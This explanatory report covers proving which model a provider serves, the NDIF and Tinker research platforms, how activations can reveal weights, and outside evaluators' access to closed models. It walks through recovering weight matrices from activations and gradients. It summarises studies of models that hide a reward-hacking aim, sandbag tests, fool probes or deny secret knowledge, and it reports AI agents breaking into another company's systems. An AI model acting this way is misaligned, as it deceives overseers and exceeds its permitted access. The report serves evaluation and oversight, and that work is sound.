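Proving which model produced an answer still takes a lot of computation, but the amount is falling quickly. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds on one GPU on average.

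Proofs need exact arithmetic, so FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. A provider that served the ordinary 16-bit version could not always prove the answers it had given, because the two versions sometimes differ. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that they disagreed on the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

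FlashProve has other limits. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that it handles at most 1,024 tokens, works only on models that use part of their network at a time, and doesn't hide the model's architecture. Solberg adds that, by default, each proof covers only the one token that follows a stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but less strictly. Neither mode covers random sampling, and an answer the provider had cut short would still pass.

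Solberg's own system, Sable, does cover a complete answer, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. It proved 4,096 tokens from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. But its proofs are larger (106 to 477 megabytes) and reveal some information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable currently suits only open-weight models.

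Other designs make different compromises. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value of a calculation and reveals only those along one path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds, but the provider must also reveal the weights on that path. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system meant for closed models that hides the system prompt and the model's reasoning and leaves ordinary serving unchanged, including random sampling.

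For closed models, these proofs can show that the weights have stayed the same. A commitment lets an evaluator record which weights they tested and lets customers check that the same weights produce the responses they receive, though it doesn't show that those weights should be called "Claude". *AViD Workshop 2026* reports considerable interest in using commitments this way, because an evaluation no longer applies if the provider has since modified the model.

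### Marking the reasoning summary

Some services hide a model's full reasoning but show a summary of it beside the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put a secret mark in that summary. Before the service launches, a trusted auditor assigns each model a different secret list of tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains an adapter that makes the model use those tokens more often in summaries. Later the auditor counts how many tokens in a published summary are on the named model's list. If there are too few, the summary probably came from another model.

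With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the test caught an average of 97.5% of substitutions on general questions and almost all on mathematics and programming. The models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. The auditor doesn't need to run the model during an audit. The answers were about as good as before.

The provider has to cooperate by letting the auditor prepare the models and using the right adapter. It could also cheat by writing the summary with the named model and the answer with a cheaper one, because the mark doesn't show which model wrote the answer. A substitute model can also forge the mark. When Zhang and colleagues trained substitutes on genuine marked summaries, up to 63% of the forgeries passed. Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced the average detection rate in mathematics to 79%.

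| Method | What it requires | Main cost | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-TAIL | A reference copy | Up to 8 GPU-minutes per audit | The sample has no clear excess of odd answers |
| Recomputation | A reference copy, and an agreed seed or zero temperature | One run through the model per answer checked | The tokens fit the named model, apart from rounding |
| FlashProve | A provider that serves a whole-number version | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time | The committed weights produce the proved tokens |
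| Reasoning summaries | A provider that uses the auditor's adapters | One adapter per model | The summary carries the named model's mark |
| Attested hardware | Secure chips and a published serving program | Under 3% of output on a busy server | The server loaded weights with a particular hash |

### Why a copy doesn't settle the question

A regulator with a full copy of a closed model cannot tell from the copy alone what the provider's servers run, because the weight files don't record where else they are in use. The provider might have handed over a safer version than the one it sells, or replaced the served model the next day. Evidence about what the service runs has to come from the service itself, through its answers, its hardware or proofs it supplies.

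The result of a test based on answers depends on which requests the verifier sends. If a provider substitutes 1% of answers at random, there is a 13% chance that none of the verifier's 200 requests will get a substituted answer. If the provider recognises the verifier's account or prompts, it can answer every test with the real model, and the verifier will find nothing wrong even with a perfect reference copy. *API-TAIL* reduces this risk by using ordinary conversations and sending each prompt once, since a program that repeats the same question ten times is easy to spot.

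A provider could not prepare for an audit in this way if the verifier chose which answers to check after customers had received them. The provider would have to save each prompt and answer in a form it could not alter later, and prove the ones the verifier picked. Proving 1% of all answers with FlashProve would currently add between 72% and 94% to the GPU time. If the provider had used a different model for 10% of the answers, a random sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one that the provider could not prove.

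## Research platforms that run experiments beside the weights: NDIF and Tinker

A verifier can study a model's internal values without receiving the model. They write the experiment as a program, send it to the machines that hold the weights, and get back only the results. This is a form of structured access, the policy Shevlane recommends in *Structured access* (2022) for keeping a model under its developer's control. Shevlane adds that the developer has to stop users from escaping its limits by modifying or reproducing the model.

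A query-only API is the simplest form of structured access, but many researchers need more access than it provides. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines how much more they need.

### What researchers said they needed

They reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and recorded how each team had reached the models it studied:

| Research area | Their own organisation's model | API | Open model | A mixture |
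|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a network computes its answers) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Alignment (making models behave as people want) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation (what models can do and how safe they are) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

None of the 44 papers on interpretability and alignment relied on an API alone. Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all academics, said that lack of access often decided which projects they took on. Eight complained that API providers disclosed too little about their models. In one published case, a writer blamed a model's odd behaviour on a training method, then learned that the developer hadn't used it on that model.

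The evaluators could do a lot with queries, though some also wanted to fine-tune models, because certain abilities only appear after further training. Interpretability researchers wanted the most access, and one told Bucknall and Trager that "you'd need everything".

Bucknall and Trager recommended that providers build a research API with logits, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and more information about each model. They left out functions for reading or changing a model's internal values, because those values are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature in 2023. NDIF now offers the functions they left out, and Tinker offers fine-tuning, both for models whose weights are already public.

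### NDIF

Northeastern University developed the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) with funding from the US National Science Foundation. It runs on GPUs at the University of Illinois. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains that academics may be unable to run even public models, since one with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. In its survey of 184 interpretability papers, 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on the MMLU test, where guessing would score about 25%.

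Researchers use NDIF through NNsight, a free library for the programming language Python. NDIF's *nnsight* lists four main functions:

- read the activations at any layer
- change them and see what happens to the output
- compute gradients with respect to intermediate values
- apply such changes to many inputs at once

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example that uses Llama 3.1 8B:

1. The researcher writes a short program with the prompt "The truth is the". It sets three of the numbers entering one layer to 10 when the model processes the last token.
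2. NNsight converts the program into an *intervention graph*, which lists the extra calculations and the points where they connect to the model's own. It sends this graph to NDIF.
3. NDIF runs the model and the extra calculations together. The three altered numbers reverse the meaning of the output, so that the model produces "lie", for example, where it would have produced "truth".
4. NDIF returns only the values that the program marked with `.save()`, in this case the model's output.

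The change applies only to that one request, so many researchers can share a single loaded model. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Anthropic's internal system Garçon let researchers run any code, so each researcher needed a separate instance of the model.

The weights stay on NDIF's machines, along with every value the researcher doesn't save, mainly for speed. In Petals, an older system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, a researcher has to download an internal value, change it and send it back. NDIF can make the change and calculate the final score on the server, and it was much faster than Petals in the team's tests of such experiments.

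The 2024 paper also describes a rule that users can't edit the model's parameters directly and must work with a copy instead. This protects researchers from one another's edits, but it wouldn't keep the parameters secret, since the copy contains the same numbers.

NDIF has no secret weights to protect so far, because the models it lists are all open. NDIF's *Get Started* mentions Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, and its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell, among others. The service is free to researchers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

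Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encouraged commercial developers to offer the same kind of access to closed models and said this was technically feasible. Such access would require stronger barriers than the current software has. According to the documentation NDIF published with its server in November 2026, a newly installed server treats users as trusted by default and runs their code in the same process as the model and its weights. An operator can move untrusted code to a separate process, but NDIF warns that this is "not a security boundary". The default is sensible for someone running a public model for themselves, but with a closed model, a user's program might read the weights and save them.

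### Tinker

Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, made Tinker its first product, according to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*. Tinker is for people who want to fine-tune a model without managing a cluster of GPUs. Thinking Machines lists these main functions:

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `forward_backward` | Runs the model on the user's data and computes gradients for the loss function the user has chosen |
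| `optim_step` | Uses those gradients to update the model |
| `sample` | Generates text from the trained model |
| Functions for saving and loading | Store the training so far, so that the user can resume it |

A Tinker user writes the training loop and can run it on a laptop while Tinker's servers do the heavy computation, as the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* explains. The user therefore controls the data, the loss function and the order of the steps without handling the base model.

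Tinker doesn't alter the base model's weights either. It trains an adapter by a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, LoRA leaves *W* as it is and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, so that the layer computes

Wx + BAx.

The rank is the number of rows in *A* and the number of columns in *B*. One example in Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook* uses a rank of 32. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, *A* and *B* would together hold 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in *W*.

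Tinker works on open-weight models, so Thinking Machines gives away no secrets by letting users download the weights they have trained. Tinker launched with Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, and InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the largest was a Qwen model with 235 billion weights.

A company could offer a similar service for a closed model by releasing the adapter and keeping the base model private, though the dimensions of *A* and *B* would reveal each adapted layer's width. An evaluator could use such a service to find out what a model can do after more training, but would learn little about how the model does it, because none of Tinker's main functions lets the user inspect activations as NDIF does.

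### How activations give away weights

Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations could infer its weights, at least approximately, without much difficulty. This takes only school algebra. Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which compute

y = Wx.

Suppose a layer takes two numbers and returns two, so that *W* has four unknown weights. An outsider can read what goes into the layer and what comes out, and records two cases:

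| Input x | Output y |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (5, 3) |
| (1, 2) | (8, 7) |

The inputs differ by (0, 1) and the outputs by (3, 4). Since the layer is linear, an input of (0, 1) must produce (3, 4), which is the second column of *W*. Subtracting this from the first output leaves (2, −1), the first column. The outsider now has the whole matrix:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 2 | 3 |
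| Second row | −1 | 4 |

For a wider layer, the outsider writes the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix *X* and the outputs as the columns of *Y*. Then Y = WX, and if *X* has an inverse,

W = YX⁻¹.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4,096² = 16,777,216 weights. Each recorded input-output pair gives 4,096 equations, so 4,096 suitable pairs determine every weight. If the layer also adds a constant to each output, the outsider needs one more pair.

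The model processes a separate list of numbers for each token, so a single prompt of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, could supply all the pairs. If the outsider can see the values on both sides of every linear layer, each layer is a separate problem, and the non-linear steps between layers don't get in the way. The attack on OpenAI's last layer left an unknown matrix because the researchers saw only the outputs. Here the outsider sees the inputs too, so no such matrix remains.

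The method works only if the outsider has the actual numbers going into and out of the same layer, and the inputs are linearly independent. If the second input above had been (2, 2), the output would have been (10, 6), which is twice the first output and adds no information. Some models never use all their dimensions on ordinary text, so the outsider might be unable to recover a few directions in *W*, however many prompts they try.

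The service must also return precise enough numbers. Suppose the second input had been (1, 1.01). The true output would be (5.03, 3.04), but a service that rounds to one decimal place would return (5.0, 3.0), the same as for the first input. The outsider would wrongly conclude that the second column is (0, 0). Rounding is weak protection on its own because the outsider can choose inputs that are further apart or average over many more pairs.

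Someone who can also *change* activations can find *W* without solving any equations. They set the layer's input to (1, 0) and read the first column of *W* from the output, then set it to (0, 1) for the second. With 4,096 inputs they could read the larger matrix the same way. NDIF's users can already set a layer's inputs, as in the example with "truth" and "lie". Gradients also reveal *W*, since the gradient of the first output with respect to the inputs is (2, 3), the first row of *W*.

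### Four safeguards and the research they hinder

A provider could keep the raw values and return only the result of an analysis. Many interpretability researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train one without seeing the activations. The provider could run the training and report how often the probe was right. Researchers can also switch off part of a network and see how its answers change, without knowing the values they switched off.

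The provider has to choose the summaries carefully, because averages are no safer than raw values. In the small example, *W* maps the average input, (1, 1.5), exactly to the average output, (6.5, 5), so a table of averages would give the outsider more equations to solve for *W*. A score such as a probe's accuracy doesn't have this problem, unless the researcher wrote the scoring program and made it return weights disguised as scores.

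Exploratory work would suffer most from this safeguard. Researchers who don't yet know what to look for often have to look through the raw values first, and a percentage won't show them a pattern they hadn't thought to test for. One interviewee thought that researchers could still map some well-understood structures without seeing the raw values, but another objected that even this would reveal a lot about the architecture.

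*Limiting volume.* The limit has to apply to the amount of data that leaves. A cap on queries would do little, because one long prompt can expose a layer. At 16 bits per weight, the 4,096-wide layer takes up about 34 megabytes. RAND's slow-exit server, which releases 400 kilobytes an hour, would take three and a half days to release that much.

Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, suggests the same approach for closed models on a future version of NDIF. Bau, one of NDIF's developers, argues that researchers can do all their legitimate work on the server and download very little. The operator could then set the download limit so low that a thief would need all users' combined bandwidth for many months or years to copy the model, and a watchful operator would very likely notice.

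Such a limit would hardly affect a researcher who wants a few thousand test scores, but some projects analyse activations from huge amounts of text. Recording one 4,096-wide layer over a million tokens produces about 8 gigabytes, which would take more than two years to leave RAND's server. Researchers on these projects would have to do the whole analysis on the provider's machines, with whatever software and computing time the provider allows.

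The provider could review each program before running it and reject any that saves both the inputs and the outputs of a layer. OpenMined, which builds tools for studying data without receiving it, offers part of what this requires. Its software runs an outsider's code as a job on the data owner's server, according to OpenMined's *Jobs API (.jobs)*. Bucknall and Trager describe a related OpenMined proposal in which auditors write code against a mock model and mock data, and the code is then run remotely on the real system.

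Review works well for an audit with a fixed plan, but poorly for a researcher who changes a few lines, looks at the result and tries again, especially if a person has to approve every change. A reviewer can also miss a weight hidden in a result that looks harmless. NDIF's original intervention graphs might be easier to check than ordinary programs because they list each operation and each value to be saved, though a determined thief could disguise those too.

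Logging who requested which values would help the provider spot an account that works through the model layer by layer, or several accounts that divide the layers among them. NDIF's server software already includes a request monitor. Logs don't stop a theft themselves, and they help only if somebody reads them in time.

Logs and code review both let the provider see exactly what an auditor is testing. The provider could then prepare for the next test, or work out a rival researcher's idea before publication. Bucknall and Trager suggest that an independent organisation could act as an intermediary between developers and researchers, and Bau proposes neutral hosts that compete with neither side. That would keep the auditor's requests away from the developer. But if the neutral host ran the model itself, the developer would have to give it a copy of the weights, taking the same risk as Meta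 and Mistral.

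## What outside evaluators find with and without access to a model's internals

NDIF and Tinker give researchers deep access to models whose weights are already public. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to study a closed model such as Claude or GPT in the same way, and developers have mostly offered query access. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries are not enough for a rigorous audit. Later experiments support much of their case, although in some of them evaluators learned more by asking good questions than by examining the model's internals.

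### Why auditors want more than queries

Casper and colleagues criticize query-only testing partly because queries test the whole service at once. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to half of a set of prompts, and a filter blocks 99% of those answers. Another model has no filter but gives dangerous answers to only 0.5% of the same prompts. The two services look the same from outside, because users of each get a dangerous answer 0.5% of the time. But anyone who bypasses the first model's filter, or steals its weights and runs it without one, will get dangerous answers a hundred times as often. An evaluator who can switch the filter off will notice the difference after a few prompts.

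Safety training can hide a model's abilities too. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the information, and a little fine-tuning may get the model to provide it. An evaluator limited to queries can therefore underestimate what a thief could do with the weights. The evaluator also can't rely on the model's explanation of an answer, which may not match the calculation that produced it.

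Even access to token probabilities reduces the number of samples evaluators need, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. If a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question once in a thousand tries, an evaluator who sees only its choices needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of catching it. An evaluator who sees token probabilities can read the 0.001 probability from a single response.

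Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see what they call "outside-the-box" information, such as code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. None of this is in the weights, so even a full copy of the model would not include it.

### What the companies are afraid of

Developers worry that evaluators will leak or steal what they see. Charnock and colleagues favour wider access but acknowledge the risk. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's width, as the attack on OpenAI's API showed, and activations and gradients may reveal weights. An evaluator could also misuse a version of the model without safety training, for example to plan a cyberattack. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time.

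People who audit several companies may also carry knowledge from one to another. Anthropic and OpenAI raised this concern in negotiations with evaluators, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time.

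*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks, including model theft, stolen credentials, accidental exposure and access that persists after it should have ended. The report draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The British think tank RUSI published it with Google's support.

Casper and colleagues propose giving auditors structured access, through an API or on site, and binding them by contract. This protects weights from theft better than it protects trade secrets, because evaluators still remember what they learned after their access ends.

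### A game with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how well auditors could find a flaw planted in a chatbot. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers trained their chatbot to pursue high scores from reward models even when this made its answers worse for the user.

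The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. The model also exploited biases left out of the second stage, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim when users asked about it.

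Four teams, who knew none of this, then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model:

| Teams | Model access | Training data | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Full weights | Yes | Yes, all three |
| One | Queries only | No | No |

The winning teams tried to provoke odd behaviour, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into features that people can often recognise.

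The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't show that access to the weights made the difference. The team that failed also lacked the training data, which contained documents describing the biases the model was exploiting. A fairer test would add one team with the weights but no data and another with the data but only queries. The sample was also very small. With four teams, if access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with only queries.

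The researchers later tried more methods, already knowing the answer. In one, they had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the text revealed information that the model withheld in its usual role. This method requires no access to internals, only an interface that lets the evaluator control whose turn the model writes. The losing team may therefore have failed partly because its interface was restrictive and partly because it didn't know what to try.

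### Looking inside a model and changing it

Later experiments suggest that the benefit of deeper access depends on how evaluators use it. Some read a model's internal values, while others fine-tune its weights. So far, there is stronger evidence that fine-tuning helps.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Tests based on answers failed when a sandbagging model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Probes that read the models' activations were more promising, but the first team had trained in behaviour that could fool the probes.

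Fine-tuning was much better at recovering the hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models' full performance. However, training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to an evaluator who mainly wants to know what a model can do.

Che and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They took models whose makers had tried to remove harmful knowledge, and attacked them with prompts and by altering the models. The success of the attacks that altered the models helped predict how well new prompt attacks would do. These predictions tended to be too high, which is the safer error for an evaluator. Fine-tuning could undo the best removal methods within 16 steps.

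Reading internals helped less in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty. The auditor is an AI agent given different sets of tools. Some white-box tools helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones in which another model wrote many varied prompts. Several tools that gave useful evidence in separate tests did not help the agent find the planted behaviour.

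In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret fact while denying that they knew it. In most of their tests, the most effective method for uncovering the fact was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let the model continue. This requires no access to the model's internals, though not every API allows it.

Researchers planted the flaws in all these experiments, so the results may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident in a much larger model. The tools for reading internals are also improving, but for now an evaluator who has to choose would probably gain more from fine-tuning and a flexible query interface than from raw activations. This is convenient for developers, who could offer fine-tuning through a service like Tinker.

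### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort access by what evaluators can do with the model, what they learn about it, and how long they have. They propose three levels, each of which includes the access in the levels below:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, including to versions without safety training or filters, and the full chain of thought | Log-probabilities, sampling settings and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Activations, gradients and fine-tuning with any loss function |
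| Information | System prompt, outline of the training data, description of the safeguards | Detailed methods behind the company's own tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

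None of the levels requires the developer to hand over the model's weights. AL3 is close to what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, though a developer who offers it still has to limit how much activation data leaves its machines.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The levels are an attempt to clarify that vague word. It may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their own reading of the code, and they acknowledge that others may disagree. The 20 business days come from the code, which treats that as enough time for most evaluations.

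In January 2026, outside evaluators often got less than the lowest level of access. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI told METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That statement is much weaker evidence than the results themselves. Government testers got more access in some cases. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American AI institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. But Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model.

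They think companies could already offer AL2 without much security risk. That seems reasonable for fine-tuning and sampling settings. A company needs to be more careful with log-probabilities, though it can limit how many it returns.

Access to unreleased models widened soon afterwards. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chain of thought. In Charnock and colleagues' terms this is still black-box access, but it covered models that the public could not query. In March, METR also reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

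### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, even if the company declines to sign the code. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate such a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the documents the Commission has requested are not enough. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

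For this purpose the Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights. "Further appropriate technical means" could plausibly cover access to activations, fine-tuning or an inspection on the provider's premises, and perhaps a copy of the model. A provider would probably argue that the Commission can learn what it needs without a copy.

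The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline when it requests access, and it can hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026.

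The Act also requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules on how evaluations work and how it selects the experts. Those rules greatly affect the risk of theft, because an expert who works on the provider's machines is one more insider, while sending an expert the weights creates another site they could be stolen from.

### METR inside Anthropic

The deepest publicly known access that outside evaluators have to a closed model's developer is voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to its employees'.

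Six METR staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it may share details when a question depends on them. The six are also separated from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

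Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether the team can read or copy weights. The rule on architecture suggests it can't, because a file of weights shows how many layers a model has and how wide they are, which is much of what Anthropic is withholding.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing the redacted material. NDTV reports that METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

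In a separate project at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined how fast the company's models were improving. It saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that the models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had previously published because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

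Nobody could have found this by querying Claude, or even with a copy of every released model. METR also used its access to check Anthropic's own conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

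The public can check much less of this than METR could, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a fair reason to redact the evidence, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement.

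### OpenAI's four assessors

After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, investigate. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt said these agents' findings often omitted key details or were wrong.

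In September, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman also promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

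| Assessor | What it examines | Access to models | Control of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Selected models and checkpoints from training | Apollo writes two reports, and OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from that run's checkpoints | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information |
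| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, with raw chains of thought | Transluce has editorial control, except for redactions and internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Problems during training runs | Models' internals, through Goodfire's own software | Goodfire will publish some findings, but mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire is the clearest case of an outside organisation working with the internals of OpenAI's models, but it is the least like an auditor. Its main readers are OpenAI's own staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work for OpenAI.

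Apollo's team of six will stay at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says the team can query intermediate checkpoints and see relevant code, datasets and the rewards given in training. With this access, which customers never get, the researchers can query earlier versions of a model that behaves badly to find out when the behaviour began, then check what OpenAI was rewarding at that point.

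Transluce has the most detailed public terms. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, using OpenAI's equipment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce isn't taking payment for the work. At least one of the models is for internal use only. Transluce can't publish results about it, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

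That restriction reduces the benefit of letting evaluators in. Outsiders can already query released models, but they can't check internal ones unless they are given access. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a serious fault in an internal model, the committee would learn of it, but the public might not.

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics raised similar concerns about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that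 no standards yet exist for such programmes, and that it expects to deepen these programmes over time.

Under the interview terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. These terms protect OpenAI from rumours, but they may also keep a problem out of the report when an employee's account is the only evidence of it.

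Both companies' programmes give assessors at least as much time as Charnock and colleagues' top level calls for, and much of the information. It is harder to say which level their access to the models fits. Apollo, METR and Transluce will mostly query OpenAI's models, though they can query versions and read reasoning that customers can't. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly whether any assessor can copy weights, and these tasks don't seem to require it.

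### How much theft risk the evaluators add

Nevo's arithmetic on insiders gives a rough estimate of how much the risk of a leak would rise if evaluators could copy the weights. Suppose 50 employees can already copy them and the company is 99.9% sure that each one won't leak them. Adding six equally trusted evaluators would raise the chance of a leak from 4.9% to 5.4%. If the company were only 98% sure of each evaluator, the chance would rise to about 16%. A developer can avoid this increase by giving evaluators access only through the copy-resistant interfaces that RAND recommends for staff, and evidence from auditing experiments suggests that evaluators would lose little from the restriction.

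Trade secrets are harder to protect. METR's staff at Anthropic may learn how the company trains its models, and Apollo will see OpenAI's code and data. A competitor might value such knowledge more than a model that will be out of date in a few months. But an evaluator needs to see some of it to judge whether training rewarded bad behaviour, which is one of Apollo's questions. Transluce needs less access and could probably do most of its work with queries, test results and transcripts.

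Where evaluators work also matters, because their own systems can be attacked. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR and used up a large amount of its credit, according to METR (2026). In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. It treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

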